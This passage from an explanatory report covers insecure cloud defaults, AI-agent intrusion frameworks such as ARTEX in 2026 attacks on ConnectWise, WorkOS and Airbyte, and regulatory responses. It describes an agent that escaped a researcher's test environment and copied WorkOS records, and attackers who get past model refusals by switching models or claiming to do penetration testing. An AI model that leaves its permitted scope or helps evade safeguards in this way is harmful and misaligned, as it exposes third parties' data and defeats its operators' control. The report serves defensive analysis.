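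The security firm VulnCheck objected, and its *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh with the complaint. The complaint received its own official record on 26 November. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* shows that the CVE programme withdrew the record six days later because it overlapped with the disputed record from 2023 and because the complaint did not identify a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model". By that reasoning, a maker that assumes a trusted network does not need to correct the lack of a login.

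The default has since begun to change. Ray's documentation in mid-November 2026 described the default in version 2.59, released on 2 October, and the plan for version 2.61.

| Ray version | Cluster on one machine | Cluster across several machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No login | No login |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off unless the user turns it on | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59 | On when a script starts Ray | Off unless the operator sets it up |
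| 2.61 (planned) | On | On |

Version 2.59 therefore protects the developer's laptop better than the large remote clusters that ShadowRay targeted. If someone starts a head node by hand and no token exists, Ray logs a warning and runs without a login. In version 2.61, starting a head node this way will fail, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Ray's documentation for that version also shows why Anyscale hesitated. Every machine and program that connects to a cluster will need the same token. Ray's launching tool will distribute it automatically, but operators who start machines themselves will have to copy it to each one, and a worker without it will not be able to join. Programs that collect Ray's performance figures will also need the token unless the operator exempts them. If a company upgrades one machine at a time, the old and new ones may not be able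 to connect. These requirements are a real burden, but mostly a one-time one, and an error message explains what to do.

The login is also fairly weak. The token never expires, Ray stores it as readable text, and anyone watching an unencrypted connection can copy it. Every holder gets full control of the cluster, so a student who needs to run one small job has the same authority as the administrator, contrary to the principle of least privilege. Operators will still need a private network, as Anyscale advises. With both in place, an intruder will have to get past the network's protections and obtain the token, whereas the ShadowRay intruders only had to find the address.

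### Amazon's metadata service after Capital One

Amazon made a similar change to its instance metadata service, which gives programs on a rented server information about that server, including temporary credentials for the customer's other Amazon services. Programs request this information at a fixed internal address. In the first version, any simple request from the server was enough to get it.

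In March 2019 an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall program at the bank Capital One. The program would fetch an address that an outsider chose and return the result, a flaw called server-side request forgery. The intruder used it to ask the metadata service for credentials, and with them copied the personal data of about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. Amazon told Senator Ron Wyden that the causes were Capital One's firewall settings and permissions broader than the bank had probably intended. This was accurate, and it was the same argument that Anyscale later made about Ray. But in November 2019 Amazon released a second version of the service that made the same mistake much less dangerous:

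1. The program sends a special type of request for a session token.
2. The metadata service returns a token that lasts up to six hours.
3. The program attaches the token to each later request for credentials.

A forgery flaw usually lets an attacker choose the address but not the type of request or what is attached to it, so they cannot complete the first step. The change would have done little to protect ShadowRay's victims, because an intruder who can run programs on the server can complete all three steps.

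Amazon left the first version working alongside the second so as not to break old programs. An attacker could still use the first version, so customers were protected only after they set their servers to require the second. Datadog's annual surveys of its customers' cloud accounts found that about 7 per cent of Amazon servers required the second version in 2022, three years after its release, about 21 per cent in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024.

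Amazon began changing its defaults during that period. Its new Linux release required the second version from March 2023, as did servers that customers launched through the website's quick-start menu from that November, and new types of server followed in mid-2024. Much of the first increase came before most of these changes, so the defaults cannot explain all of it, and security scanners had also been prompting customers to switch. The 7 per cent figure is clearer evidence. Three years after one of the best-known breaches in cloud computing led to a free, well-documented but optional protection, more than nine servers in ten were still open to the same technique.

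As at Vercel, the new defaults did not change existing servers, and Ray's users will also have to upgrade before its new defaults can protect them. Until then, their clusters will keep accepting jobs from anyone who can reach them. pepy.tech's *ray* lists version 2.56.1, in which the login is still off, as the most downloaded over a recent quarter, with 14 per cent of downloads. Version 2.59 was new, and the totals include automated downloads, so they are a poor guide to what clusters run.

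## Autonomous attack agents against cloud services in autumn 2026

Attacking an open Ray cluster took little skill, because it ran any code a stranger sent. Most cloud services take more work to attack, because an intruder has to find a neglected server, try several weaknesses and work out what each stolen credential gives access to. From the summer of 2026, attackers could hand much of this work to AI agents. The best-known program for running such agents is ARTEX.

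### What ARTEX is and how it spread

ARTEX is a software framework built for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone break into its systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among several agents, which use an AI model to choose commands, run them and decide what to try next. According to Coker's *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* (2026), the agents build a graph of the machines and weaknesses they find, so one agent can start from what another has discovered.

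ARTEX has no model of its own. According to the FBI, operators can connect it to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, or to others such as DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. If one model refuses a task, the operator can switch to another and keep the rest of the system.

A developer called "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer had intended it for authorised tests and took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copied and adapted it, and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, was available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. This count is not a reliable measure of the number of attackers, because it excludes panels behind a firewall and may include those of legitimate testers.

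Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers ARTEX currently the most prominent framework but names five others, including Cairn and PentAGI. Removing one of them from GitHub achieves little because, as the NCSC puts it, "different tools come and go" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that intruders gained privileged access in under three hours in the FBI's fastest reported cases, and that Canadian officials have handled incidents that moved just as fast. Nobody has published an average, and the intrusions at WorkOS and Airbyte took longer.

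### South Korean banks and ConnectWise

One early campaign targeted South Korean financial institutions. The FBI reports that the attackers were financially motivated and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. According to Coker, the security firm CrowdStrike traced a campaign of this kind to an attacker based in China, who used ARTEX to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

The attack on ConnectWise had the potential to spread much further. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which run other companies' IT. Its Cloud Backup product had access to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, and Coker describe what happened:

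1. In the four days to 14 October, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. More than 151,000 attempts failed, an average of over 460 per account.
2. On 15 October it turned to ConnectWise, which noticed suspicious activity that day.
3. The group took over the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications. Its agents used the applications' credentials to sign in to customers' tenants.
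4. In some tenants the agents explored the directory, changed privileged roles and added new credentials to applications.
5. On 17 October ConnectWise discovered the unauthorised access to its application identities. It shut down Cloud Backup and several other services.

The fourth step makes recovery harder because an added credential may still work after ConnectWise has replaced the stolen one. ConnectWise therefore told customers to check their tenants for unauthorised changes.

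ConnectWise and Drift had the same structural weakness, a single supplier with standing access to many customers. The group got into multiple companies with one supplier's credentials, after its password guesses had gained it nothing. A list of approved network addresses, like the one that protected Okta, might have stopped the agents if Microsoft 365 had enforced one for these applications. The agents signed in from the address range the group was already using.

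#### Were 2,250 tenants breached?

Sources disagree about how many tenants the intruders entered. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, while Coker and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* say the agents tried to sign in to that many.

The figure comes from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October. In the sentence Kapko quotes, Microsoft wrote that ARTEX had helped the group "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, at a pace of 2,900 attempted sign-ins a minute. "Reach" is ambiguous, but the rest of the sentence is about attempts. Microsoft did not say how many tenants were compromised. It found further activity in "multiple customer environments" and warned that even a successful sign-in did not prove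 that the group had accessed or stolen data.

The agents therefore probably targeted more than 2,250 tenants, but the number they entered is unknown and may be far lower. The FBI's wording is accurate only if it means that the stolen credentials could have given access to all of those tenants.

At 2,900 attempts a minute, the agents could have tried every tenant once in about 47 seconds. But Microsoft also gives that figure for the peak rate of failures during the earlier password guessing, so it may not describe the pace of the ConnectWise attack.

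### WorkOS: four missing protections

WorkOS sells login services to software companies. On 30 October it found that an outsider had copied records from an internal tool that its sales and customer-facing staff used to look up accounts. The tool combined data from several systems, so access to it alone exposed contact details, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from support and Slack conversations. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder reached its login services or their data.

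WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identifies four missing protections:

- **Network restriction:** anyone on the internet could send requests to the tool.
- **A strong credential:** the tool accepted a predictable one meant for developers' own machines.
- **A rate limit:** once logged in, the intruder could request records as fast as the tool would supply them.
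- **Adequate monitoring:** no alarm drew attention to the intrusion in time.

The intruder was an ARTEX agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher later came forward and confirmed deleting the data.

The agent first got into the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. No one noticed until later that day, after the copying had finished, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

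Either of the first two protections would probably have prevented this intrusion, while the other two could only have reduced the loss. A human intruder could also have done the same thing in five days, so the agent's speed doesn't explain why WorkOS failed to stop it. An alert on 26 October would have given staff four days to act before the bulk copying began.

Speed probably mattered more in finding the tool. A skilled human looking for a way into a login provider might never have checked its sales software.

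WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger built-in protections, but this one was still on the old one. Microsoft's redesign had the same problem with Azure AD Graph.

### Airbyte: from first probe to shutdown

Airbyte's hosted service, Airbyte Cloud, moves data between business systems and stores the credentials it needs to do so. In *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, Tricot (2026), the company's chief executive, thinks the attacker most likely used ARTEX and blames the incident on two weaknesses in parts of the service open to the public.

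One was in a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. Tricot says only that the server had "insufficient security controls".

The other was that the Connector Builder, which customers use to connect Airbyte to new data sources, could reach Airbyte's internal network. Tricot does not explain how the attacker exploited this. A service that contacts addresses chosen by its users should not be able to contact private systems, as the Capital One breach had shown seven years earlier.

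| Event | Pacific time | Time since first probing |
|---|---|---|
| Probing begins | 16 November, 2:18 am | 0 |
| Attacker reaches the build pipeline and its secrets | 11:00 am | 8 hours 42 minutes |
| Attacker first reads customer credentials | 6:20 pm | 16 hours 2 minutes |
| Staff escalate a security incident | 10:36 pm | 20 hours 18 minutes |
| Airbyte completes the shutdown | 17 November, 4:45 am | 26 hours 27 minutes |

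Airbyte confirmed, or could not rule out, that the attacker had read the credentials of about 20 per cent of Airbyte Cloud customers. It found no evidence that the attacker took the data customers were transferring. But shutting down Airbyte did not cancel the stolen credentials, which gave access to customers' other systems. Airbyte finished its first round of calls and emails to customers at about 1 pm on the 17th, nearly 19 hours after the attacker began reading credentials.

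#### The altered images

On 25 November, eight days after the shutdown, the attacker published altered images (ready-to-run software packages) of Airbyte's main software and nine of its connectors on the Docker Hub registry. The images could send credentials to an outside server. They affected some transfers in Airbyte's own cloud, as well as people who installed them to run Airbyte's open-source version.

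The first altered image appeared at 7:02 am. Airbyte detected the problem and began blocking downloads at 11:42 am, and had replaced every altered image by 1:40 pm. Airbyte had revoked keys and identities on the night of 16 November, yet the attacker could still publish. Tricot doesn't explain why. One likely explanation is that Airbyte missed a publishing credential among the stolen build secrets, much as Cline had left an exposed npm token active.

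#### New credentials and the isolated product

Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have narrower permissions. The attacker took 7 hours and 20 minutes to get from the build secrets to the customer credentials, long enough for a one-hour credential to expire. But as in the Drift theft, narrow permissions are the more reliable protection, because a job that builds software shouldn't need access to customers' credentials.

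The new design presumably covers Airbyte's own credentials. It cannot make a customer's database password expire after an hour unless the customer's database supports that.

Airbyte Flex, the company's hybrid product, provides better evidence for structural protection. Flex customers run the part that handles their data on their own infrastructure, completely isolated from Airbyte Cloud, and the breach did not affect them. Tricot does not say whether the attacker tried to reach those systems. Still, a single break-in at Airbyte could not expose Flex customers' credentials the way it exposed those in the shared service. The drawback is that these customers must run and protect some of the machines themselves.

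Airbyte has also hired testers who continuously attack its systems with AI agents. This is a sensible use of the same technology. The testers have found no further weaknesses, but their results cover only the attacks they tried.

### Do the frameworks change attackers' techniques or targets?

On 30 November CISA stated that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques "or the vulnerabilities they target", but do increase the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes that attackers try. CISA's claim that targets are unchanged therefore refers only to the kinds of weakness attacked.

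Most of the evidence supports CISA's position on techniques. The FBI's list of observed ARTEX activity includes exploiting weak administrator passwords, leaked credentials and interfaces with no login. In one case the agents forged an administrator's token using a key that nobody had replaced, the same kind of failure that Storm-0558 exploited in 2023. In another they requested credentials from a cloud metadata service, as the Capital One intruder had in 2019. The NCSC also told organisations that none of the weaknesses it had seen exploited was new.

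The FBI sorted these activities into ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This is only limited evidence of continuity with earlier attacks, because the catalogue's categories are broad enough to fit most intrusions. Investigators may also miss a new technique because they don't know what to look for.

Some evidence goes against CISA's statement about vulnerabilities. Greig reports Amazon's finding that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw with no patch, while breaking into several Asian universities. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes Google's observation of a framework turning flaws into working attacks by itself. Human attackers have long done both, but if agents start finding unknown flaws routinely, prompt patching will protect fewer of their victims.

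The larger change is in which systems attackers examine closely. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only simple automated scans. Agents, he argues, make it practical to examine an ordinary company's old interfaces, forgotten websites and past code changes. The FBI similarly finds that ARTEX is good at exploiting supplier portals, sales-support systems and other software that gets less protection than a company's main products. WorkOS's internal tool is software of this kind.

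CISA's statement is therefore mostly right about methods but could mislead an organisation that has relied on being too obscure to attack. CISA seems to understand this risk, since it also advises organisations to remove systems from the internet and limit permissions.

The total scale is harder to measure. Greig cites incident-response firms that had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, but these figures do not show how many involved AI. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) groups the three companies together. However, *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), by Trigger.dev's chief technology officer, reports only that an attacker read some customers' environment variables, and does not mention an AI framework.

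### What speed changes for detection

An alarm can prevent a theft only if people notice it, decide what to do and cut off the intruder before the theft happens:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the theft

At Airbyte, 6 hours and 9 minutes passed between escalation and full shutdown. If staff had escalated the incident when the attacker reached the build secrets, the same response would have finished 14 hours and 51 minutes after the first probe, which was 71 minutes before the attacker read any customer credentials. Better detection alone might therefore have protected those credentials, assuming the attacker did not speed up in response.

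The same response would be too slow against an intruder who gains privileged access in three hours, even if the alarm sounded at the first probe. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a live system offline may take an hour. That decision may take longer at night. Microsoft points out in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) that agents keep working at weekends and on holidays. ConnectWise shut down its services on a Saturday, and Airbyte completed its shutdown before dawn on a Tuesday.

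Defenders have one advantage because current frameworks are noisy. A company can hardly miss thousands of failed logins in a minute if anyone is watching for them. But the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be designed for stealth. At Airbyte, Tricot describes the attacker's early probing as "regular user behavior", so even current attacks are not always noisy.

CISA recommends that organisations approve and test their emergency measures in advance and name the people who may use them. For example, an engineer on night duty could have standing permission to cancel every token belonging to a suspicious application, which removes most of the time spent deciding.

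Software could respond even faster, but a false alarm might then cut off a hospital's records or stop a shop's payments. An attacker who understood the trigger could also set it off deliberately. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, does not consider autonomous defences mature enough to rely on. Automatically cancelling one session or token is a reasonable compromise, because a mistake affects less of the business and staff can reverse it quickly.

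### Limits that work at any speed

Some protections work without anyone having to respond to an attack. Scanning faster does not help an agent reach a service that is inaccessible from the internet, and guessing 151,000 passwords does not get it past a login that requires a physical security key. Such keys would not have helped ConnectWise's customers once the group had the application's credentials, because a program signs in without a person present to touch a key. The main protection for programs is to limit their permissions. A backup service may need to read a company's files, but it rarely needs permission to change administrators' roles.

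A rate limit reduces the attacker's advantage. Suppose an internal tool holds 30,000 customer records and employees look up at most 60 an hour. An agent making 50 requests a second could copy everything in ten minutes. If each account were limited to 60 records an hour, the agent would need 500 hours, or nearly three weeks. WorkOS's intruder went unnoticed for five days, and in that time the rate-limited agent could copy 7,200 records, about a quarter of the total. The limit would not stop the theft, and an agent with ten accounts could work ten times as fast, but the limit would give slow monitoring some time to detect the theft.

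Separating systems and accounts limits what one intrusion can reach. At Airbyte, a barrier between the Connector Builder and the internal network would have closed one of the two original routes. Requiring a second person, using a separate account, to approve each new release could have stopped the altered images if the stolen credential couldn't bypass the approval.

Incomplete protection is less valuable when attackers search exhaustively. Suppose a company has 200 internal tools, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of lacking an essential control.

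| Company's position | Attacker checks | Chance of finding at least one weak tool |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tools, 1% weak | 5 tools | 5% |
| 200 tools, 1% weak | All 200 | 87% |
| 100 tools, 1% weak | All 100 | 63% |
| 200 tools, 0.1% weak | All 200 | 18% |
| 100 tools, 0.1% weak | All 100 | 10% |

In the first two rows, the targets are equally well protected, but an agent that can check everything is about 18 times as likely to find a way in as a person with limited time. Reducing the rate of mistakes, which a common platform with safe defaults can do, helps more than removing half the tools. Real mistakes tend to occur together and agents miss some of them, so the exact percentages matter less than the comparison.

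Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means keeping everything out of attackers' reach except what people need for their work. Judging by the table, the tools that remain should also have better defaults. For companies like WorkOS, defensive minimalism also makes finishing a migration more important than it may seem when only a few per cent is left.

### What model makers can do about misuse

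Companies that make AI models have three main ways to try to stop attackers from using them: watching for abuse, training the models to refuse harmful requests, and giving wider access only to users they have checked.

#### Usage monitoring

A company that hosts its own model can see patterns across many requests, even when each one looks harmless. The best-known example is Anthropic's November 2025 report on AI-led espionage, which describes how a Chinese state-linked group used Claude in a campaign that September. Anthropic detected the activity and banned the accounts. SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* says the group targeted about thirty large organisations and breached only a few, with little human involvement.

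Monitoring did not prevent those few breaches, but it gave Anthropic a record of the operation that no victim could have assembled alone. Providers can also alert one another. In *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft committed to disabling malicious users' accounts or limiting their access, and to notifying other AI providers when it found attackers using those providers' services.

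Banning an account stops an attacker only until they get another one. Criminals such as TeamPCP (UNC6780) sell stolen AI credentials, and Martin reports that the NCSC also blames illegal resellers of model access. When an attacker uses stolen credentials, the provider may see a genuine customer's account behaving strangely, much as Salesforce saw activity that appeared to come from Drift.

#### Refusals and vetted access

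Refusals have a different weakness, because attackers and penetration testers make many of the same requests. A request to test a login page does not show whether the owner has agreed to the test. In the 2025 espionage case, the operators told Claude that they were doing defensive security work. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to people trying to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

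Vetted access is meant to solve this by checking the user instead of relying on the request. A provider can confirm a tester's identity and employer, then allow that account to do work the model would refuse for others. It can also require proof that the tester has permission to attack a particular system. This is a good arrangement for the strongest models, but the provider still has to protect approved accounts from theft and keep agents within the permitted test. The researcher whose agent reached WorkOS had no malicious intent and might well have passed such a check.

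#### Cheap models with few safeguards

All three methods work only on models whose providers use them. The FBI reports that Chinese models are the most common on the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that investigators have analysed, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. They are capable and cheap, and the FBI notes that they have no observable safeguards when the operator presents the work as penetration testing.

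The FBI gives no percentages, and investigators can only analyse the systems they find. More careful attackers may use other models and be missing from the sample. Even so, attackers evidently do not need the leading American models to cause serious damage. If an attacker runs an open model on their own machines, no provider can see the requests or close the account.

Safeguards on leading models are still worthwhile because a stronger model could find flaws that a cheap one misses, and keeping it from attackers gives defenders time to find those flaws first. But such safeguards could not have protected WorkOS's internal tool, which an attacker could open with only a predictable credential.

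## Designing flaws out or patching them: vendor pledges and EU law

Vercel, Anyscale and Airbyte added protections after attacks or public criticism showed what was missing. Governments have tried to get makers to add them earlier. In May 2024 CISA launched a voluntary pledge based on its 2023 guidance, and later that year the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes similar duties compulsory.

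### The CISA pledge

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is for makers of business software, including cloud services. A company that signs it promises to try in good faith, over the following year, to make measurable progress on seven goals:

1. Get more customers to use multi-factor login.
2. Reduce default passwords, meaning those that every copy of a product shares.
3. Reduce whole classes of vulnerability, such as SQL injection.
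4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of legal action.
6. Publish prompt and complete records of flaws, including the type of mistake behind each one.
7. Give customers better evidence of intrusions, such as activity logs.

Companies can choose which products to start with and which class of vulnerability to reduce. If a company makes no progress on a goal, CISA only encourages it to explain what it tried.

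The pledge began with 68 companies. It had 248 after six months, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 in 2025. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Bright Defense, puts the number at 367 in July 2026. The 2025 list includes Microsoft, GitHub, Salesforce and ConnectWise, but not Salesloft, Vercel or WorkOS.

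A company could meet all seven goals and still suffer a theft like the one at Drift, because none of them covers how much access a connected application gets or where it stores its tokens. The seventh goal is more relevant to the cases here, because free logs would have given the Commerce Department the records it lacked in 2023.

#### What signatories reported

The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* describes five companies' progress after six months. Amazon Web Services had begun requiring multi-factor login for administrator accounts, and since April 2024 nearly 700,000 of its customers had enrolled for the first time. Microsoft had introduced a similar requirement for several cloud services. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, had turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said that customers were installing more patches as a result.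 Okta had met three of the pledge's seven goals, and Sophos had met the core requirements of all seven.

The largest of these improvements came from changing a default or making a protection compulsory. But it is hard to tell how many were due to the pledge, because companies that are good at security have the most reason to sign. Amazon said on the day it signed that it was already "well aligned" with the goals, Fortinet had met several of them beforehand, and Sophos already required multi-factor login.

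Most signatories had published little. After six months, Jack Cable, who helped lead the work at CISA, knew of about 15 concrete reports. In June 2025, after the first 68 companies had reached their deadline, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from ten. That page understates the work done, since it omits Okta and Sophos, which had described their progress to The Record.

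CISA does not enforce the pledge or check whether companies keep it. Cable told The Record that the agency would not remove companies that failed to report, because their silence would be visible on the progress page. He also wanted an independent organisation to assess the results, so that CISA would not be judging its own scheme. But the page omits some companies that have something to report, so a company's absence from it does not show that the company failed to report.

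AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House had similarly uneven results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, and the totals ranged from 13.3 to 83.3 per cent. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 23 per cent. A company with a low score may have done work it didn't disclose, but customers can't rely on that work.

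#### The programme in 2026

The pledge was still open in 2026, but the programme behind it had lost much of its support. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led it, left CISA in April 2025 under the Trump administration's resignation offer, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the campaign's future was in doubt. *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (Washington Technology, 2025) shows that CISA still had a programme manager for the campaign that June. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was still recovering from large staff cuts in October 2026.

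The US government also gave up a stronger measure. Since 2022 it had required its software suppliers to attest that they followed certain secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may now set their own requirements.

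Some newer American efforts focus on finding and fixing flaws. Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes a government scheme for sharing and patching flaws that AI discovers. In August more than 200 companies signed a letter on cyber defence. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), an opinion piece in CyberScoop, notes that it has no binding targets. Its three measures are coverage, the speed of containing an attack and whether fixes work.

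CISA still argues for better design. In its August 2026 review of vulnerabilities, it found that 41.5 per cent of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws belonged to types that had been among the most common nearly every year since 2019. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that the agency blames makers' culture rather than technical difficulty for the survival of these flaws. The agency is probably right about SQL injection, which programmers have known how to prevent for decades.

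### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers any such product that a company supplies commercially in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act came into force in December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027.

A maker must start with a risk assessment that considers both the product's intended use and uses it could reasonably foresee. The assessment determines how the Act's security requirements apply. Among other things, the product must:

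- reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- have a secure default configuration and a way to restore it;
- prevent unauthorised access, for example with a login;
- have a limited attack surface;
- reduce the damage from a successful attack;
- record relevant activity, unless the user opts out.

Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, with an easy way to turn them off.

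The duties depend on a risk assessment, so makers have room to argue about what they must do. Anyscale could once have said that Ray was intended for private networks, where it needed no login. After the first ShadowRay campaign, it would have been much harder to claim that nobody could foresee exposed clusters. The Act is therefore stricter than the CVE programme, which deferred to Anyscale's own security model.

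Makers can assess most products themselves before attaching the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Makers of "important" products, such as browsers, password managers and identity management software, can do this only if they follow recognised standards. Firewalls and some other products always need an outside assessment. So the main check on ordinary software is that a national authority may investigate it later.

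#### Handling vulnerabilities

The maker must fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates free of charge, with an exception for some custom-made business products. It must do so for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. It must also test the product regularly, give outsiders a way to report flaws, and publish information about the flaws it has fixed.

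The Act also requires makers to keep a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that must cover at least the top-level dependencies. For a commercial product built like ESLint, the minimum list would include file-entry-cache but not flat-cache or keyv, so the maker would need a fuller list to check quickly for a worm like ChainDrop.

The maker must also take care when choosing other people's components, including free ones. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Many companies have depended on volunteers' code without contributing repairs, so this requirement could help overworked maintainers.

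#### Reporting

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They apply when a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. They also cover products already on the market.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
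| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The reports go through one platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This duty should prevent messages like Salesloft's first notice about Drift, which asked customers to reconnect without mentioning a theft. But some ARTEX intrusions gain privileged access in under three hours, so even a warning sent on time will mostly help users the attacker has not yet reached.

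More than fifty security specialists objected to an earlier draft of the Act in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that reporting unpatched flaws to governments within 24 hours would create a store of secrets that spies or criminals could steal and governments could misuse. The final Act lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing on details in some circumstances. This reduces the risk without removing it, because that team still has the report.

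Reporting had been compulsory for less than three months by early December 2026, too short a time to show whether it makes products safer. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would give companies a single entry point for the incident reports required by several EU laws. This would reduce paperwork without weakening the Cyber Resilience Act's design duties.

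#### Fines

Breaching the main security and reporting duties carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €250 million. The maximum is €10 million or 2 per cent for breaching most other duties, and €5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities misleading information. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which may worry its maker more than the fine.

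These powers are EU law's clearest advantage over CISA's pledge. Their effect will depend on national authorities, which need staff who can judge a risk assessment for a browser or a coding agent.

### Open-source projects, hosted services and exclusions

#### Open-source projects

The Act does not cover free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small library on npm has no duties under it, even if thousands of companies use the library. Those companies must make sure the library does not compromise the security of the products they sell.

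The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain problems, but cannot be fined under the Act.

The boundary is less clear when a company gives software away to sell something else. Signs of commercial activity include charging for the software and using it as a platform to sell other services. Anyscale gives Ray away but sells a hosted version, so a regulator could reasonably treat Ray as commercial.

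The Act mostly doesn't cover package registries, because hosting other people's packages does not by itself count as supplying them. It therefore does not require most of the changes GitHub made to its defaults after Shai-Hulud.

#### Hosted services

The Act covers a hosted service as part of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without the service and the product's maker developed the service or is responsible for its development. For example, a smart lock's maker is responsible for the cloud service that opens the lock from a phone. By the same reasoning, the assessment of a coding agent that runs on a developer's machine would probably include the maker's own cloud service.

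The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover software that customers use only through a website, although customers are least able to inspect or change the structure of these products. This excludes much of what went wrong at Drift, Vercel and WorkOS. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers many cloud providers and requires them to manage security risks and report significant incidents. However, it regulates how an organisation runs its systems and does not set the same duties on the defaults of each product.

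#### Products under other rules

The Act excludes several kinds of product because other EU laws already regulate them. These include medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment. The Act also excludes products made only for national security or defence, and some spare parts identical to the originals.

A product that reaches the market before December 2027 does not have to meet the design duties unless the maker substantially modifies it later. A router sold in November 2027 may therefore stay in use for years with an unsafe default.

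### Can AI fix flaws fast enough?

Mozilla argues that defenders can now find all the defects in a product. If so, these design duties may soon matter less. AI made discovery faster in 2026. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

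The share of these flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, or 1,400 in every 100,000. If the total has doubled and the share has not changed, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. If AI had mainly been finding obscure flaws that no attacker would use, the share should have fallen. Attackers may also not yet have got to some of this year's flaws, so the final number could be higher.

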